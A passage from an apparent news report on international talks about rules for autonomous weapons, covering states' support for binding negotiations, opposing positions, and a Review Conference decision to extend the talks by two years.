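By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. But the forum decides by consensus, and Turkey had said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia wanted the group to remain a place for discussion.

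The group sent its report to the convention's Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, and recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the open questions. The conference extended the talks by two years, A News reported.

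The elements are not legally binding. Until governments agree on something stronger, autonomous weapons remain subject to the existing law of war and to national policies such as the American directive, which the Pentagon could replace well before the new talks end.
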